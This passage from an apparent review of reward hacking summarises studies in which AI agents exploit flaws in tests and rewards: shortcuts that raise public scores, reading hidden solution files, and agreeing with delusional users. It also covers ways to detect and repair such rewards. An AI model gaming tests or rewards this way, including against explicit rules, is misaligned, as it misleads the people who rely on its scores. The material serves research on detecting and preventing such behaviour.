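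A capable attacker can find more flaws in tests than fixed templates do. Gupta and Joshi report that an attacker that revised its attempts found a wrong solution that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, compared with 18.4% for a single attempt. The tests that language models wrote to close such gaps rejected a correct solution 61.9% of the time.

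A search before training would also need repeating as the policy improves. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of wrong answers that a verifier correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger. The search also doesn't show which of the false positives it finds will become more common during training. The check by Luo and colleagues predicted this for robot rewards.

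### Telling agents to respect validity

If a reward still has gaps, a designer can instruct the agent not to exploit them. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on seven AI agents. The agents repeatedly edited a program that made predictions from a table of data, to try to improve its score on a public test set. They did not undergo reinforcement learning during the experiment.

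Each of the three tasks had a shortcut that raised the public score but not the score on a hidden test set. In one, the rows were grouped, for example by measuring device, and each group had an arbitrary offset. An agent could estimate a group's offset by averaging that group's training data. This worked on the public test, which contained the same groups, but not on the hidden test, where every group was new. In another, near-copies of the test rows were hidden in the training data. The third had random labels, so the only way to score consistently above 50% was to fit the public labels.

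Two language models judged whether each final program relied on a shortcut and classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. A rule warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%, but the effect varied widely between agents. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made little difference (55.6% without the request and 56.3% with it).

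The result without the rule is open to dispute, because averaging by group is reasonable if future data will come from the same groups, and the basic prompt asked only for a high score. The rate with the rule is harder to excuse. Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main cause, since six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classified as hacking.

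The difference between runs classified as hacking and the others was much clearer on the hidden test set than the effect of the rule. On the two tasks that involved predicting a number, the median increase in error from the public to the hidden test was 1.005 for runs classified as hacking and 0.012 for the others. The judges had access to the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but it does illustrate the value of a trusted measure that the agent can't optimise.

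*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants exploits in text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution. Fixed code records when an agent uses one, so no judge is needed. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it in all five models tested, but did not eliminate it. Harder games generally led to more hacking, and an agent that had hacked once usually did so again in later games. The code detects the planted exploits exactly, but cannot detect any others. It also counts any reading of the hidden file as hacking, even if the agent was only exploring and never used the solution.

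### Finding the exploit in a prompt

A trained policy stores what it has learned in billions of numbers that people can't read. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, instead used the reward to improve a model's written instructions. In each round, one language model attempts some tasks, and a second reads the attempts and their rewards and proposes revisions to the instructions. Revisions that raise the reward can be revised again in later rounds.

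Biddulph and Carroll tried this on three faulty rewards. One rewarded a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question whenever a hint pointed to it. Another rewarded agreement with delusional beliefs, but only for users who appeared to trust AI. The third used a language model to grade answers to word puzzles, and answers could score higher by leaving out the self-criticism the user had asked for.

When the optimised instructions led to frequent hacking, they usually described the exploit openly. Models that learned the same exploits through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning. In these experiments the method detected hacking, and deleting the instructions that led to it made it less frequent and raised the true reward.

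Several choices favoured the method. The exploits were simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, so they were hard to detect in the trained models' reasoning. In most runs, the second model was explicitly asked to look for exploits, and the model that cleaned up the instructions was told which exploit to remove. The cleaned instructions improved only the model following them, not one already trained on the faulty reward.

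Prompt optimisation may still be useful for checking a reward before training. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts to converge, so a designer could first optimise a prompt against a new test harness, read the result and fix the harness. This wouldn't work for the heating controller unless a language model operated it.

### Repairing a reward with human feedback

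Once a designer knows that a reward is faulty, people's judgements can help to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward and learn only a correction:

repaired reward = original reward + correction

The procedure trains a policy on the current reward. People then compare the policy's behaviour with that of a *reference policy*, such as an existing controller. The procedure fits the correction to the reward using their choices, then repeats the cycle. These comparisons focus people's attention on the behaviour that the faulty reward encourages. Unlike methods that keep a policy near its starting point, the procedure doesn't need the reference policy to perform well.

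Suppose the heat pump's original reward had no temperature penalty. A new controller uses 5 kWh and leaves the offices at 12°C, while the old thermostat uses 60 kWh and keeps them at 20°C. The original reward is −5 for the cold day and −60 for the warm one, but people prefer the warm day. The correction could add more than 55 points to the warm day or subtract more than 55 from the cold one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour subtraction, because they expect most reward hacking to come from rewards that are too high for bad behaviour. They also discourage any correction where the original reward already matches people's choices. They weaken both preferences over successive rounds, in case the original reward was wrong in some other way.

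In simulated tests of reward hacking, the method consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives, including learning an entire reward function from preferences, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. These results are direct evidence that a check during training can reduce reward hacking. However, a formula generated the simulated annotators' choices from the true reward, so those choices reflected everything that mattered and followed stable preferences.

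The correction can also use only information that the system records. If the heating controller's data include electricity use but no temperatures, people may correctly reject every cold day, but the correction cannot detect that those days were cold. The designer would first have to install a thermometer in the offices.
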